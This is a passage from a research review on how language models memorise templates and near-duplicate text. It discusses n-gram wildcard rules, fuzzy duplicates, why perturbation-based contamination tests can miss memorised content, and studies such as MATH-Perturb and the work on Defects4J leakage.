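The boundary between templates and algorithms is less sharp. An addition algorithm works on the numbers it receives, whatever words surround them. The numbered-list template contains a small algorithm, adding one, but applies it only where the layout matches. A stored method for one type of mathematics problem has the same structure, with a longer output rule. A model that appears to add one may instead be using a stored table of pairs (12 after 11, 13 after 12), which would fail on numbers beyond the end of the table.

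### Predictions that fit patterns with wildcards

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often small patterns with slots describe what a model predicts next. Simple statistical language models look up every place in the training text where the last few tokens occur and count what came after them. A run of n tokens is called an n-gram. Nguyen's rules treat each of the last few tokens, up to seven, in one of three ways: they keep it, drop it as if it were not there, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any single token. Each rule then predicts

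probability of token t = (times the pattern occurs with t next) / (times the pattern occurs with any token next)

In an invented example, the phrase "the tired dog" occurs 4 times in the training text, and "slept" comes next in 3 of them. A rule that keeps all three tokens of this context gives "slept" a probability of 75%. A rule that replaces "tired" with a wildcard also counts phrases such as "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". If it matches 200 times in total, with "slept" next in 20, the probability is 10%. A third rule would drop "tired" and count the places where "the" comes directly before "dog".

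A wildcard rule is a small template that gives the same output whatever fills its slot. In one unseen story, the model had to continue "Roxy loved to". The model and its best-matching rule both predicted "play". The rule applies to a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to", so the child's name fills the slot. The story continued with "climb", so the rule covers this input but gives the wrong output.

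Nguyen trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and examined about 22,000 predictions on 100 unseen stories. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether both favoured the same token. The rule and the model agreed 65.6% of the time when the rules could only keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens. Allowing rules to drop tokens raised agreement to 71.1%, and adding wildcards raised it to 78.0%. On Wikipedia, with a larger model, the highest agreement was 68%.

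These numbers overstate how much the model relies on such rules. Nguyen chose the best of several hundred rules after seeing the model's prediction, so adding wildcard rules gives more chances of a match even if the model uses nothing like them. GPT-4 also wrote the TinyStories texts from templated prompts, which probably made them more formulaic than ordinary writing. Nguyen presents the rules as descriptions and not explanations, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit a given context. The study therefore shows that the model produces output on new text that a collection of small templates would explain.

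The rules fitted best where five models, trained on the same stories in different orders, made similar predictions, even in rare contexts, so the regularities the rules describe are not accidents of one training run. Nguyen also trained a model with 1.4 billion weights for ten passes, until it overfitted (its error kept falling on the training stories while rising on unseen ones). When this model was given only the last few tokens, its predictions eventually got worse on both sets of stories. Nguyen suggests that it was using its capacity to memorise long contexts whole instead of keeping the statistics of shorter ones. If so, verbatim memorisation can displace the kind of partial matching that a template needs.

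A model that fits n-gram rules well does not necessarily store n-gram counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can represent any n-gram model in principle but may not rely on n-gram statistics in practice. When the probabilities of the next symbol were arbitrary, transformers learned n-gram models less well than methods that simply count.

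### Passages that a model can complete from a pattern

Wildcard rules predict one token at a time. Over a whole passage, exact reproduction may come from a pattern even if the model has not stored that passage. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, separated such cases from others among the passages memorised by Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They counted a passage from the Pile as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then sorted the memorised passages into three categories:

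- Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as Bible verses, software licences and standard web page code.
- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a repeating or incrementing pattern, such as "Go Go Go" or "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection covers everything else, mainly passages that are rare in the training data and follow neither pattern. (Ghosh and colleagues use the same word for a different measure.)

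A program identifies the patterns from the text alone. It splits the passage into pieces, converts hexadecimal numbers such as 0xf1 to decimal, and tries different lengths for the repeating unit. In the second reconstruction example, it finds two series, 23, 24, 25 and 241, 242, 243, with the same punctuation between them. If every series either repeats or rises by a constant step, the passage is a candidate for reconstruction.

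Recollection rose from 4.49% of memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, while reconstruction hardly increased. Prashanth and colleagues infer that even the smallest models had learned to continue patterns that repeat or increment almost as well as the largest. One would expect this if the patterns need little storage and apply to many texts.

Unpredictable prompts made memorisation more likely in recitation and recollection. An unusual opening often occurs before only one continuation, so it can uniquely identify the stored text. Unpredictable prompts did not have this effect in reconstruction, perhaps because an ordinary opening is enough to start a common pattern.

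The experiment does not establish that the models stored templates. Prashanth and colleagues note that a model could reconstruct a sequence that never appeared in training, but all the memorised passages they studied came from the training data. A model can continue "Go Go Go" just by copying from the prompt. The incrementing sequences are stronger evidence because the next number isn't in the prompt, but a general ability to count would also produce them.

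The reconstruction category also leaves out most templates. Prashanth and colleagues count copies of the continuation, so the standard wording of a licence after a rare owner's name would count as recitation. If the licence repeats the name further down, a continuation that includes it may have few exact copies and would then count as recollection. The researchers acknowledge that much of the recollected code follows patterns their program does not recognise, and that recollected prose is often legal or religious text. They suggest that the model memorises small differences between versions of the same text, such as the wording of a translation or the numbering of a legal clause. The share of reconstruction is therefore a poor estimate of how much memorised text depends on templates.

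The later paper *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tested the boundaries between the categories by training convolutional neural networks to classify forms of memorisation under different groupings. With three classes, the score was 83.1 when one class combined reconstruction with recollection, and 78.9 when it combined reconstruction with recitation. Four-class groupings that kept reconstruction and recitation apart scored no higher than about 63, but comparing them with the three-class groupings is unfair because more classes make the task harder. The difference between the two three-class groupings is easier to interpret, and it fits the suspicion that recollection contains many passages that follow a pattern.

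### Changed numbers and synonyms

Searching for exact copies misses cases where a model keeps the structure of a training text but changes some words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for these cases by replacing each word with its part of speech. Their syntactic templates are sequences of four to eight parts of speech that recur in a body of text. For example, article–adjective–noun–preposition–article–adjective–noun matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class".

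These sequences are much looser than templates in the sense used here, because they contain no fixed words and do not determine what comes next. They are closer to grammatical constructions. Models use them heavily. In summaries of film reviews, an average of 95% of model outputs contained at least one common six-word sequence, compared with 38% of human-written texts.

To find out where the sequences came from, Shaib and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They identified the 50,000 most common six-word sequences of parts of speech in a sample of 10 billion training tokens. These included 75% of the model's syntactic templates but only 34% of other sequences drawn at random. Part of this gap is expected, because they had selected the templates for being frequent in the model's output, and ordinary grammar makes some sequences common in any text. The result shows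 that the structures the model uses most are common in its training data, but not that it copied them from particular texts.

In a second experiment, more relevant to memorisation, Shaib and colleagues took passages from among the most repeated in the training data, gave OLMo the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the original. On average, the model had memorised 5.3% of the passages when the wording had to match exactly, and 6.4% when only the sequence of parts of speech had to match. They also report a range of 0.8 to 3.1% more texts memorised under the looser definition. The second count can never be lower than the first, because an exact copy always has the same parts of speech. By these averages, there is about one passage with changed words for every five exact copies.

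In one example, the training text gives average rents for industrial buildings in Peterson. The model kept the sentences but changed both prices to $13.92 and "Class B" to "Class A". This looks like a template with slots for the prices and the class of building, but the model may have copied another page word for word, since property websites often reuse such sentences with different figures. Shaib and colleagues do not report checking for this. In another example, "owner" became "proprietor" and "marketing consultant" became "advisor". These changes are harder to attribute to a template, because the training texts are unlikely to contain the same sentence with a range of synonyms in each place. The second change also replaces two words with one, so the parts of speech no longer match exactly and the example seems to fall outside the researchers' own definition.

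Output that meets the looser definition therefore resembles a filled-in template, but the model may have stored a pattern, altered a single stored text, or copied a variant that the researchers did not compare with the output.

### Learning one passage from many variants

Researchers can test whether models combine information from similar texts by adding such texts to the training data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye did this in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) while looking for ways to detect the use of copyrighted texts. They inserted ten versions of an artificial passage into a set of books, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books, and tested whether its prediction errors could be used to identify the passages it had seen. They measured the test's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a passage the model has seen above one it has not, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC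 was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten identical copies. When nine of the ten copies each had 4 of their roughly 100 tokens replaced, it was 0.87. The altered copies (fuzzy duplicates) had therefore helped the model memorise the original.

A larger study by the same researchers, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), measures how much each altered copy contributes. They used 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and included a random half of them in the training data, each as one original and nine altered copies. In separate runs, they inserted between one and ten exact copies for comparison. They call the contribution of each altered copy ρ, where 1 means it is as effective as an exact duplicate and 0 means it has no effect. For example, if an original and nine altered copies produce the same AUC as 6.4 exact copies, the nine altered copies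 are equivalent to 5.4 exact ones, so ρ is 0.6.

The following results are for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model.

| Change to each altered copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every two stretches of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted at the same places | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
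| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Three other models with about 1 to 3 billion weights gave similar results for replaced tokens. The highest value, 0.83, comes from copies that contain all the original words in the right order, with a little noise between stretches. When Shilov and colleagues scattered the same 20-token stretches separately through the training data, ρ was only 0.48. The model had therefore learned both the stretches and how they fit together, despite the unrelated tokens between them. A model needs a similar ability to learn a template with a slot, because it has to connect the fixed parts on either side of contents that vary. The researchers suggest that attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, learns to give the inserted tokens little weight, but they have not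 tested this.

Most of the replacement experiments made changes in different places in each copy, whereas licence notices vary in the same places every time. Shilov and colleagues also tried changing the same positions in every copy, which is closer to a template with slots, and found that the choice of positions made little difference.

Because the researchers chose the training texts, the experiment shows that the variants caused better memorisation of the original, which makes it stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs. It also shows that models pool what they learn from similar texts, which a stored template requires. But the researchers tested only the original passage, which appeared once in the training data. They did not test whether the model could continue the passage correctly with new words in the changed positions, so it remains open whether models also learn an output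 rule that works for new slot contents.

Paraphrases contributed less than copies with a few random errors, and they contributed more when they shared more wording with the original. The GPT-4o paraphrases kept an average of 29.4 four-token sequences from the original and had a higher ρ than the Llama paraphrases, which kept 7.7. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory is mostly syntactic, meaning that it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. Meaning had some effect, since plausible replacements worked better than random ones, but the advantage was only 0.11 when 10 tokens changed.

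This conclusion may not apply to larger models. Shilov and colleagues caution that they used small models and added the passages during brief further training. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A model that treats translations as duplicates could store content whose fixed part is an idea expressed in many ways. A definition based on fixed tokens would not cover such content.

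Real training data contains many near-copies from which models could learn templates. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that a passage with about 1,000 exact copies had another 4,000 versions that differed by no more than 14 edits per 100 tokens. Some of these versions come from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which have almost the same text apart from the name and a few details. Another common filter removes repeated runs of 50 tokens, but it would miss many of these versions because scattered changes leave no repeated run that long.

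### Memorisation in bursts

If a shared pattern helps a model memorise texts, the model may memorise texts of the same kind at about the same time. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, tracked which sequences models had memorised during repeated passes over the training data. When the data came from several sources, the models memorised each sub-dataset in a distinct burst, and the bursts followed a consistent order. Neither steady accumulation nor how recently the model had seen a sequence explains this result.

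Panwar and colleagues conclude that memorisation, like generalisation, depends on recognising patterns. Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help on unseen data, while more complex ones did not. A template could generalise, as the numbered-list rule does to lists the model has never seen, or it could be a complicated pattern that may fit little beyond the training texts.

However, bursts are indirect evidence of stored patterns. If all the sequences in a sub-dataset are about equally hard to predict and the model improves on them at the same rate, they will pass any fixed test for memorisation together, even if the model stores each one separately. The timing also does not show which parts of a pattern are fixed and which are slots. To show that a template caused a burst, researchers would have to change the pattern without changing how hard the sequences are to predict.

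Panwar and colleagues found that larger models sometimes memorised data with weak or no patterns later than smaller models did. They call this "overthinking" and interpret it as a sign that the models look for patterns first. By contrast, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that larger transformers needed fewer repetitions to memorise random sequences of zeros and ones, which have no structure to discover.

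The two findings may be compatible, since Panwar and colleagues claim only that the delay can happen. In the experiments with random sequences, models also became faster at memorising new sequences after they had memorised many others. After such practice, even a single-layer transformer could memorise a 100-bit sequence from a few exposures. The old and new sequences had no content in common, so the models carried over a reusable way of storing and retrieving sequences. A similar effect could contribute to a burst in ordinary text by speeding up memorisation of one kind of document, even if the model has not stored a template for it.

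## Why sensitivity tests miss some memorised content

A sensitivity test misses a memorised template if every altered input in the test falls within the template's coverage and the template's output is right for all of them. Suppose the template has the pattern P, accepts the slot contents V and gives the output f(v) for contents v, and the test uses the altered inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₘ. The model's performance stays level if, for every i,

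xᵢ = P(vᵢ) for some vᵢ in V, and f(vᵢ) is the right output for xᵢ

A perturbation can expose a memorised template in two ways. It can change the template's fixed parts, so that the input no longer matches the template and the model loses its stored answer. Or it can keep the fixed parts but change the right answer, so that the model gives the stored answer where it is wrong.

### Four memorised items and four perturbations

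The table below applies this condition to four items. Its verdicts follow from the definitions, not from measurements. They assume that the model uses a template only when all the fixed parts match exactly and has no other way to get the right output.

The poem is Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", stored word for word with no slots. The prompt ends at "So twice five miles of fertile ground", and the next line begins "With walls and towers". The licence header is the MIT notice described earlier. The bug fix is a widely copied correction that stops a loop from running one extra step, stored with slots for the variable names. The textbook problem is the one about choosing a committee of 4 from 11 people. It is stored with slots for the numbers and the kind of people, along with an output rule that calculates the answer.

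| Memorised item | Character noise in the fixed parts | Renaming | New numbers | Changed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Exposes | Exposes: "Kubla Khan" is fixed | Exposes: "five" is fixed | Exposes: the prompt forbids the word "walls", but the model prints it |
| Licence header | Exposes | Misses: the owner is a slot | Misses: the year is a slot | Exposes: the owner reserves all rights, but the model grants permission |
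| Bug fix | Exposes | Misses: variable names are slots | Exposes: constants are fixed | Exposes: the program now needs the extra step, but the model removes it |
| Textbook problem | Exposes | Misses: the kind of people is a slot | Misses: the rule recalculates | Exposes: two people refuse to serve together, so the answer is 294, but the model gives 330 |

Renaming is a common way to test code models, but it exposes only the poem. Rewritten mathematics benchmarks usually change the numbers, which does not expose the stored method for committees. Character noise exposes memorised content only if it lands on a fixed part of the prompt. If 10 tokens of a 40-token prompt are in slots, noise in one random token misses the fixed parts 25% of the time, and noise in two random tokens misses them about 6% of the time.

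In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) observed a real case of this kind in machine translation. They trained a model on 48.2 million English-German sentence pairs, and counted a sentence as memorised if the model produced its exact training translation from no more than the first three quarters of the English. One such sentence was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses". Its training translation, "Warum in Peru studieren?", leaves out "Spanish Courses". The model gave the same incomplete translation when "Spanish" was changed to "University", "Short" or "Summer", but translated the whole line when "Why" was changed to "You".

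The model behaved as if it had stored a template with a slot for the kind of course. Whether a test would detect this depends on how it scores the output. Comparing each output with the stored translation would show no drop in score for the three new kinds of course, but comparing it with a correct translation would show that the model had ignored part of the input.

Across 520 memorised sentences, the model still produced the stored translation after 51.65% of one-word substitutions near the end of the sentence and 16.65% of those nearer the beginning. Part of this difference arises because Raunak and Menezes selected sentences whose stored translations the model could produce without the ending. Even so, about one in six of the earlier substitutions also left the translation unchanged.

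Image generators can also reproduce a fixed layout around a part that varies. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, studied pictures from online shops that reuse one product photograph with many different designs. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, could reproduce the room around a rug or shower curtain while the design on it followed the prompt. Of 108 product phrases, 43 produced at least one such layout, and the researchers identified 67 layouts in total. They found fewer signs of this copying in newer models. Changing "Floral" to "Galaxy" in the prompt changes only the design, so it would not expose the memorised layout. Duplicate-image search can also miss these near copies, and an existing detector of memorised images classified only 59.5% of the outputs correctly.

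### Tolerance to damage in the fixed parts

A model may still recite an item when a test damages the item's fixed parts. Djiré and colleagues suggest that very heavy duplication could train a model to tolerate noise around the duplicated item. Small changes would then have little effect, and the sharp drop would come only after larger ones. The model would tolerate small changes to that item without having learned anything that applies more widely.

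A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a prompt contains several separate cues of five tokens each, and the model recalls the item if any one of them is intact. If a test alters each token independently with probability p, then

probability that a given cue survives = (1 − p)⁵

probability that at least one of m cues survives = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)⁵]ᵐ

| Probability of altering each token | Recall with one cue | Recall with four cues |
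|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 59% | 97% |
| 30% | 17% | 52% |
| 50% | 3% | 12% |

PEARL, the test described earlier, stops at 5%. At that strength, the model with four cues would almost always recall the item, so the test would find almost no drop. Real cues differ in length and overlap, so these figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate how often the test misses memorised content.

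Some evidence suggests that memorised text can be harder to disrupt than other text. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They compared these with paragraphs where it got at most the first 10 tokens right. They then replaced one token of the prompt at a time with a random token and measured how much the model's continuation changed. On average, across 50 paragraphs from each group, the memorised continuations changed less.

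Stoehr and colleagues found that changing the prompt disrupted memorised paragraphs less, on average, than unmemorised ones, which is the opposite of what the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis predicts. They suggest that an unmemorised continuation usually has several almost equally likely alternatives, so a small change can make the model switch to one of them, while a memorised continuation has no close rival. However, some memorised paragraphs depended on very few tokens. In one case, replacing the word "email" reduced the match by 45 of 50 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. Averages therefore hide large differences between paragraphs, and a sensitivity test may detect one memorised paragraph and miss another.

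Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a much larger drop for memorised sequences than for unmemorised ones, which seems to conflict with this result. But the scores for their unmemorised sequences had little room to fall, since they averaged only about 0.05 to 0.4 before the perturbation. Those scores measured agreement with the training text. Stoehr and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring changes in the model's own output.

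The finding by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues that low-redundancy text is more fragile would fit the calculation above, since redundant text gives a model more than one way to recognise it. Tests would then work best on distinctive text and worst on boilerplate, where templates are common. But the study is hard to interpret. It defines the redundancy of a text as

1 − (1 / log₂|V|) × Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

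where |V| is here the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability of token v. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this formula gives values between 1 and 2, and the value rises as the text becomes less predictable. A measure of redundancy should fall in that case. The reported averages, between 4.15 and 4.45, do not fit the formula at all. The abstract also describes redundant content as more fragile, while the results section reports the reverse. The link between redundancy and fragility is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

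There is little direct evidence that duplication causes noise tolerance. Raunak and Menezes grouped their memorised sentences by the number of copies in the training data. Substitutions near the end of the sentence left the stored translation unchanged in 43% of cases for sentences with one copy, 63% for two, 50% for three, 34% for four and 70% for five. Earlier substitutions did so in 18% of cases for one copy, 12% for two and between 27% and 28% for three to five. The figures for earlier substitutions give the idea some support, but only 29 memorised sentences had three or more copies. Popular benchmarks may have far more than five copies.

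### What survives in a damaged passage

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how several kinds of alteration affected Pythia 1B's recall of speeches it had memorised. Attributing a speech to the wrong source barely changed the model's loss (0.14, compared with 0.15 for the unaltered speech), but placing a speech in the middle of an unrelated book raised the loss to 0.66. When Slonski inserted a full stop after every ten words, the model predicted nearly every word correctly except the one immediately after each full stop. A test that scored a long continuation would therefore show only a small drop in accuracy.

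Rewording raised the loss much more. Slonski rewrote each speech with synonyms and placed five other rewritten versions before it. The loss rose to 1.26 for memorised speeches, compared with 1.7 for unmemorised speeches treated the same way. Slonski interprets this gap as a sign that some memory remains. But famous speeches may also be easier to predict than the comparison speeches. A model that had never seen the famous speeches would provide a better baseline.

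In the same study, Slonski trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect when the model was using memorised text. Some of the sequences the probe flagged had a high average loss, which is unusual for memorised text. Slonski examined 1,000 of them by hand and found that 79.2% were mostly memorised but contained a few tokens that the model predicted badly. Many came from reused formats, such as web pages where only a product's name and specifications change.

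These sequences resemble templates whose slot contents the model cannot guess. A test that requires exact recitation or a low average loss would miss them. The percentage depends on one person's judgement, though, and the probe also mistakenly flagged phrases such as "Click here to…", which Slonski does not count as truly memorised.

### The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes

Templates and noise tolerance could each explain why Defects4J and CVEFixes had such low sensitivity when Djiré and colleagues renamed variables. If a model has stored a bug fix with slots for the variable names, the renamed code still fits the template. If it has stored the fix word for word but tolerates noise, renaming alone may change the text too little to stop recall, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge for some memorised items.

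Other measurements suggest that models have seen much of Defects4J. According to *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024), 80% of Defects4J is in The Stack, a large collection of public code. StarCoder, one of the eight models that Djiré and colleagues tested, was trained on a version of this collection. In the 2024 study, the older model codegen-multi correctly predicted runs of five tokens from the benchmark 82% of the time, and CodeLlama 7B and Gemma-2 27B did so 64% of the time. The Llama 3.1 models showed less memorisation.

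Java code is often predictable, so a high score does not prove memorisation. Two newer benchmarks, BugsInPy and BugsCpp, showed less sign of leakage in almost all the models, but they contain Python and C++ programs, which may be harder or easier to predict than Java. Still, it is unsafe to treat low sensitivity as evidence that Defects4J is uncontaminated, given these scores and its presence in The Stack.

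*ASAD* (2026), a paper on automated debugging, argues that memorisation has little effect on current results. It cites the lower leakage in newer models and its own highest repair rate, 32.5% on the benchmarks it used, arguing that a model that simply retrieved stored solutions would have a near-perfect rate. But the 32.5% rate only rules out a model that retrieved nearly all the fixes from memory. A model could have memorised a third of the fixes, or have memorised more and failed to retrieve them when given the faulty code.

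*CausalRepair* (2026) uses Defects4J-Trans, a version of the Defects4J benchmark with code rewritten to behave in the same way. The CausalRepair system fixed 289 bugs, compared with 97 for the baseline DeepSeek model. The paper concludes that memorisation is unlikely to be the sole explanation for the system's success. The size of the improvement supports this conclusion, but the underlying model may still have relied on some stored fixes, because rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming, can leave the code within the range that a bug-fix template covers.

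Low sensitivity may also have nothing to do with memorised items. Some benchmarks contain shortcuts, which are surface cues that let a model answer without solving the intended problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this explanation on MNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps:

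100 × (score after perturbation − chance score) / (original score − chance score)

If a task has three possible answers, for example, a system whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% keeps 65% of its above-chance performance. When the researchers removed all the nouns, systems that answered without a reasoning step kept between 36% and 72% of it on MNLI. On ANLI, a similar benchmark whose makers tried to exclude shortcuts, they kept 14% to 29%.

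If memorisation explained the robustness on MNLI, models should handle perturbed items better when the originals are in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo for the first sentence of each item, then compared items with and without a match. Across 80 comparisons, the average difference was less than one percentage point, and only 7 showed a clear difference, not all in the same direction. The search is stronger evidence about the OLMo models than about the other two open models, whose training data is not public. It also shows only whether the first sentence was in the data, and matches for long second sentences were too rare to compare in the same way.

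The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from 368 new items that the models could not have seen. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their above-chance performance on items written in the style of MNLI (50% to 75%) than on items written to avoid MNLI's best-known cues (37% to 57%). When the perturbation instead removed words such as "not" and "never", which often signal a contradiction in MNLI, the seven models tested kept more of their above-chance performance on the items written to avoid the cues.

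A similar shortcut could produce the low scores on CVEFixes. If a model identifies vulnerable programs by certain library calls, renaming variables will not change its answer. Background knowledge can have the same effect. On a set of biomedical yes/no questions, the six models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without seeing the evidence passages. Generalisation, stored fixes or shortcuts could each explain the low scores on the two code benchmarks, and we cannot distinguish between them by renaming alone.

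### Ways to find what the tests miss

One remedy is to change the parts that a template keeps fixed. In the translation study, Raunak and Menezes placed an exclamation mark before each memorised sentence, and the model gave a new translation for 339 of the 520 sentences. For example, the stored translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" left out "of Italy", but the new one included it. The new translations scored 84.00 on an automatic measure of quality, compared with 54.57 for the stored ones.

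This method needs no training data and only one extra run per sentence. But it produced no usable new translation for about a third of the memorised sentences, and the exclamation mark was the best of five symbols the researchers tried. A tester who does not know which parts of an item are fixed may choose a change that still fits the template.

Changing a condition so that the stored answer becomes wrong is more reliable, but it requires a new correct answer. For a bug fix, someone has to write a new specification, a correct program and tests that distinguish the old fix from the new one. Djiré and colleagues left changes to program behaviour for future work. Even the 368 new sentence pairs took considerable effort. Two language models wrote most of the second sentences, 14 volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any pair with a disagreement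 or a reported problem. Even then, only one person had labelled most of the remaining pairs.

As in other sensitivity tests, performance can drop after such a change for reasons besides memorisation. For example, the altered input may push the model towards one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this bias. Testers therefore need to check whether the altered input makes the model favour one answer.

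Researchers can also compare models trained with and without the item. This measures the effect of the training data directly, so it works even if the template covers every perturbed version of the item. The main drawback is the computing power needed to train many models. Researchers can use small models in place of a commercial one, but those may memorise different things.

To detect a template, researchers have to remove every text that shares it, because removing a single copy is not enough, as the stock-option notices showed. But for the committee problem, that could remove most of the examples that teach combinations. If performance then fell, researchers could not tell whether the model had lost a stored recipe or the examples from which it learned a general method.

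Researchers can also search the training data for the item if the developer has published that data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used an existing index that counts exact matches, so each search takes little compute. The index for OLMo 3 was not yet available, so they searched the training data for OLMo 2. They looked for runs of 13 tokens and found the first sentence of 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, but only 21% of items in MNLI. Long second sentences appeared in only 1% to 4% of cases. The data therefore contained much of ANLI's source text but few of the finished items.

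Exact searches miss paraphrases and reformatted copies, and can also miss templates. For example, every run of 13 words in the question "In how many ways can a club choose a committee of 4 from its 11 members?" contains the number 4, so a search for 13-word runs would not find the same question about a committee of 3. Searching for shorter runs would find more versions, but also many unrelated texts. Even an exact match shows only that the model had a chance to memorise the item.

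## Solution methods applied where they do not fit

A model can memorise a method for solving a problem, not only a passage or an answer. As with the committee problem, changing the numbers and names does not reveal that the method was memorised, but adding a condition that makes the method give the wrong answer can.

Researchers have run several tests of whether models apply a familiar method to problems where it does not fit, and models often do. This may not count as memorisation, because a solver who understands a method can also apply it too widely.

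### Hard perturbations of competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It uses the hardest problems (level 5) in MATH, the collection of school competition problems described earlier. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote two new versions of each problem: a simple perturbation, which the original method still solves, and a hard perturbation, which it does not. Both versions had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer, so that a model could not succeed by recalling the old one. A second annotator checked each answer. After discarding faulty items, the researchers had 279 problems, each in three versions.

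Most of the simple versions only change numbers. For the hard versions, the annotators made changes such as raising the degree of a polynomial or removing a symmetry that the original solution relied on. These changes are hard to notice from the wording. When Huang and colleagues used a standard measure of text similarity to search for the original of each hard version, the right one nearly always ranked first.

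They tested 18 models, which had to reason step by step without running any code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | Original | Simple perturbation | Hard perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
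| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, by between 5 and 32 percentage points. Most models' scores changed much less on the simple versions. The exception was MetaMath, a model specialised in mathematics. It solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple versions and 5.2% of the originals from the test set. Benchmarks that change the numbers in a problem can detect this kind of memorisation, in which a model knows particular training problems, but they would show no sign of it in o1-mini.

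### Three presenters at a round table

One of the problems shows how a method can work on every simple perturbation and still fail elsewhere. Ten people sit at a round table, and three are picked at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, and in 10 of these the three sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

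In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and that person's two neighbours can present first and third in 2 ways. This gives 20 favourable choices and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly deduced that the three presenters must sit in consecutive seats, but it applied only this condition and answered 1/12. The second presenter must also sit between the other two, which is true for only 2 of the 6 orders in which three neighbours can present.

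For a table of n people, the original method gives

n / (number of ways to pick 3 from n) = 6 / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

This is right for every table of four or more people. With 12, for example, it gives 3/55. A model that had stored the method as a template would therefore pass any test that changed the number of people, their names or the reason for picking them. The template's coverage also includes the ordered version, but its output there is wrong.

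Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not always make this mistake. Huang and colleagues ran the hard version 20 times, and the model was right in half of the runs, so it could evidently solve the problem. They attribute 3 of the 10 wrong answers to its use of the old method.

In a second example, the original problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The only solution is 5. The hard version replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest solution. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13 but gave both instead of just 10. These were its only errors on the problem. Huang and colleagues call this memorisation of the desired outcome, though the model's method did fit the new equation. The model may have memorised the original question, but textbook equations so often ask for all solutions that a general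 tendency to list every solution would have the same effect.

### Memorisation or difficulty

The lower scores on the hard versions are weak evidence of memorisation, because the annotators were told to write problems that need "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills". A model that had never seen MATH would probably also score lower on them. A fair comparison would need equally difficult problems that do not resemble an easier, well-known one, and MATH-Perturb does not include any.

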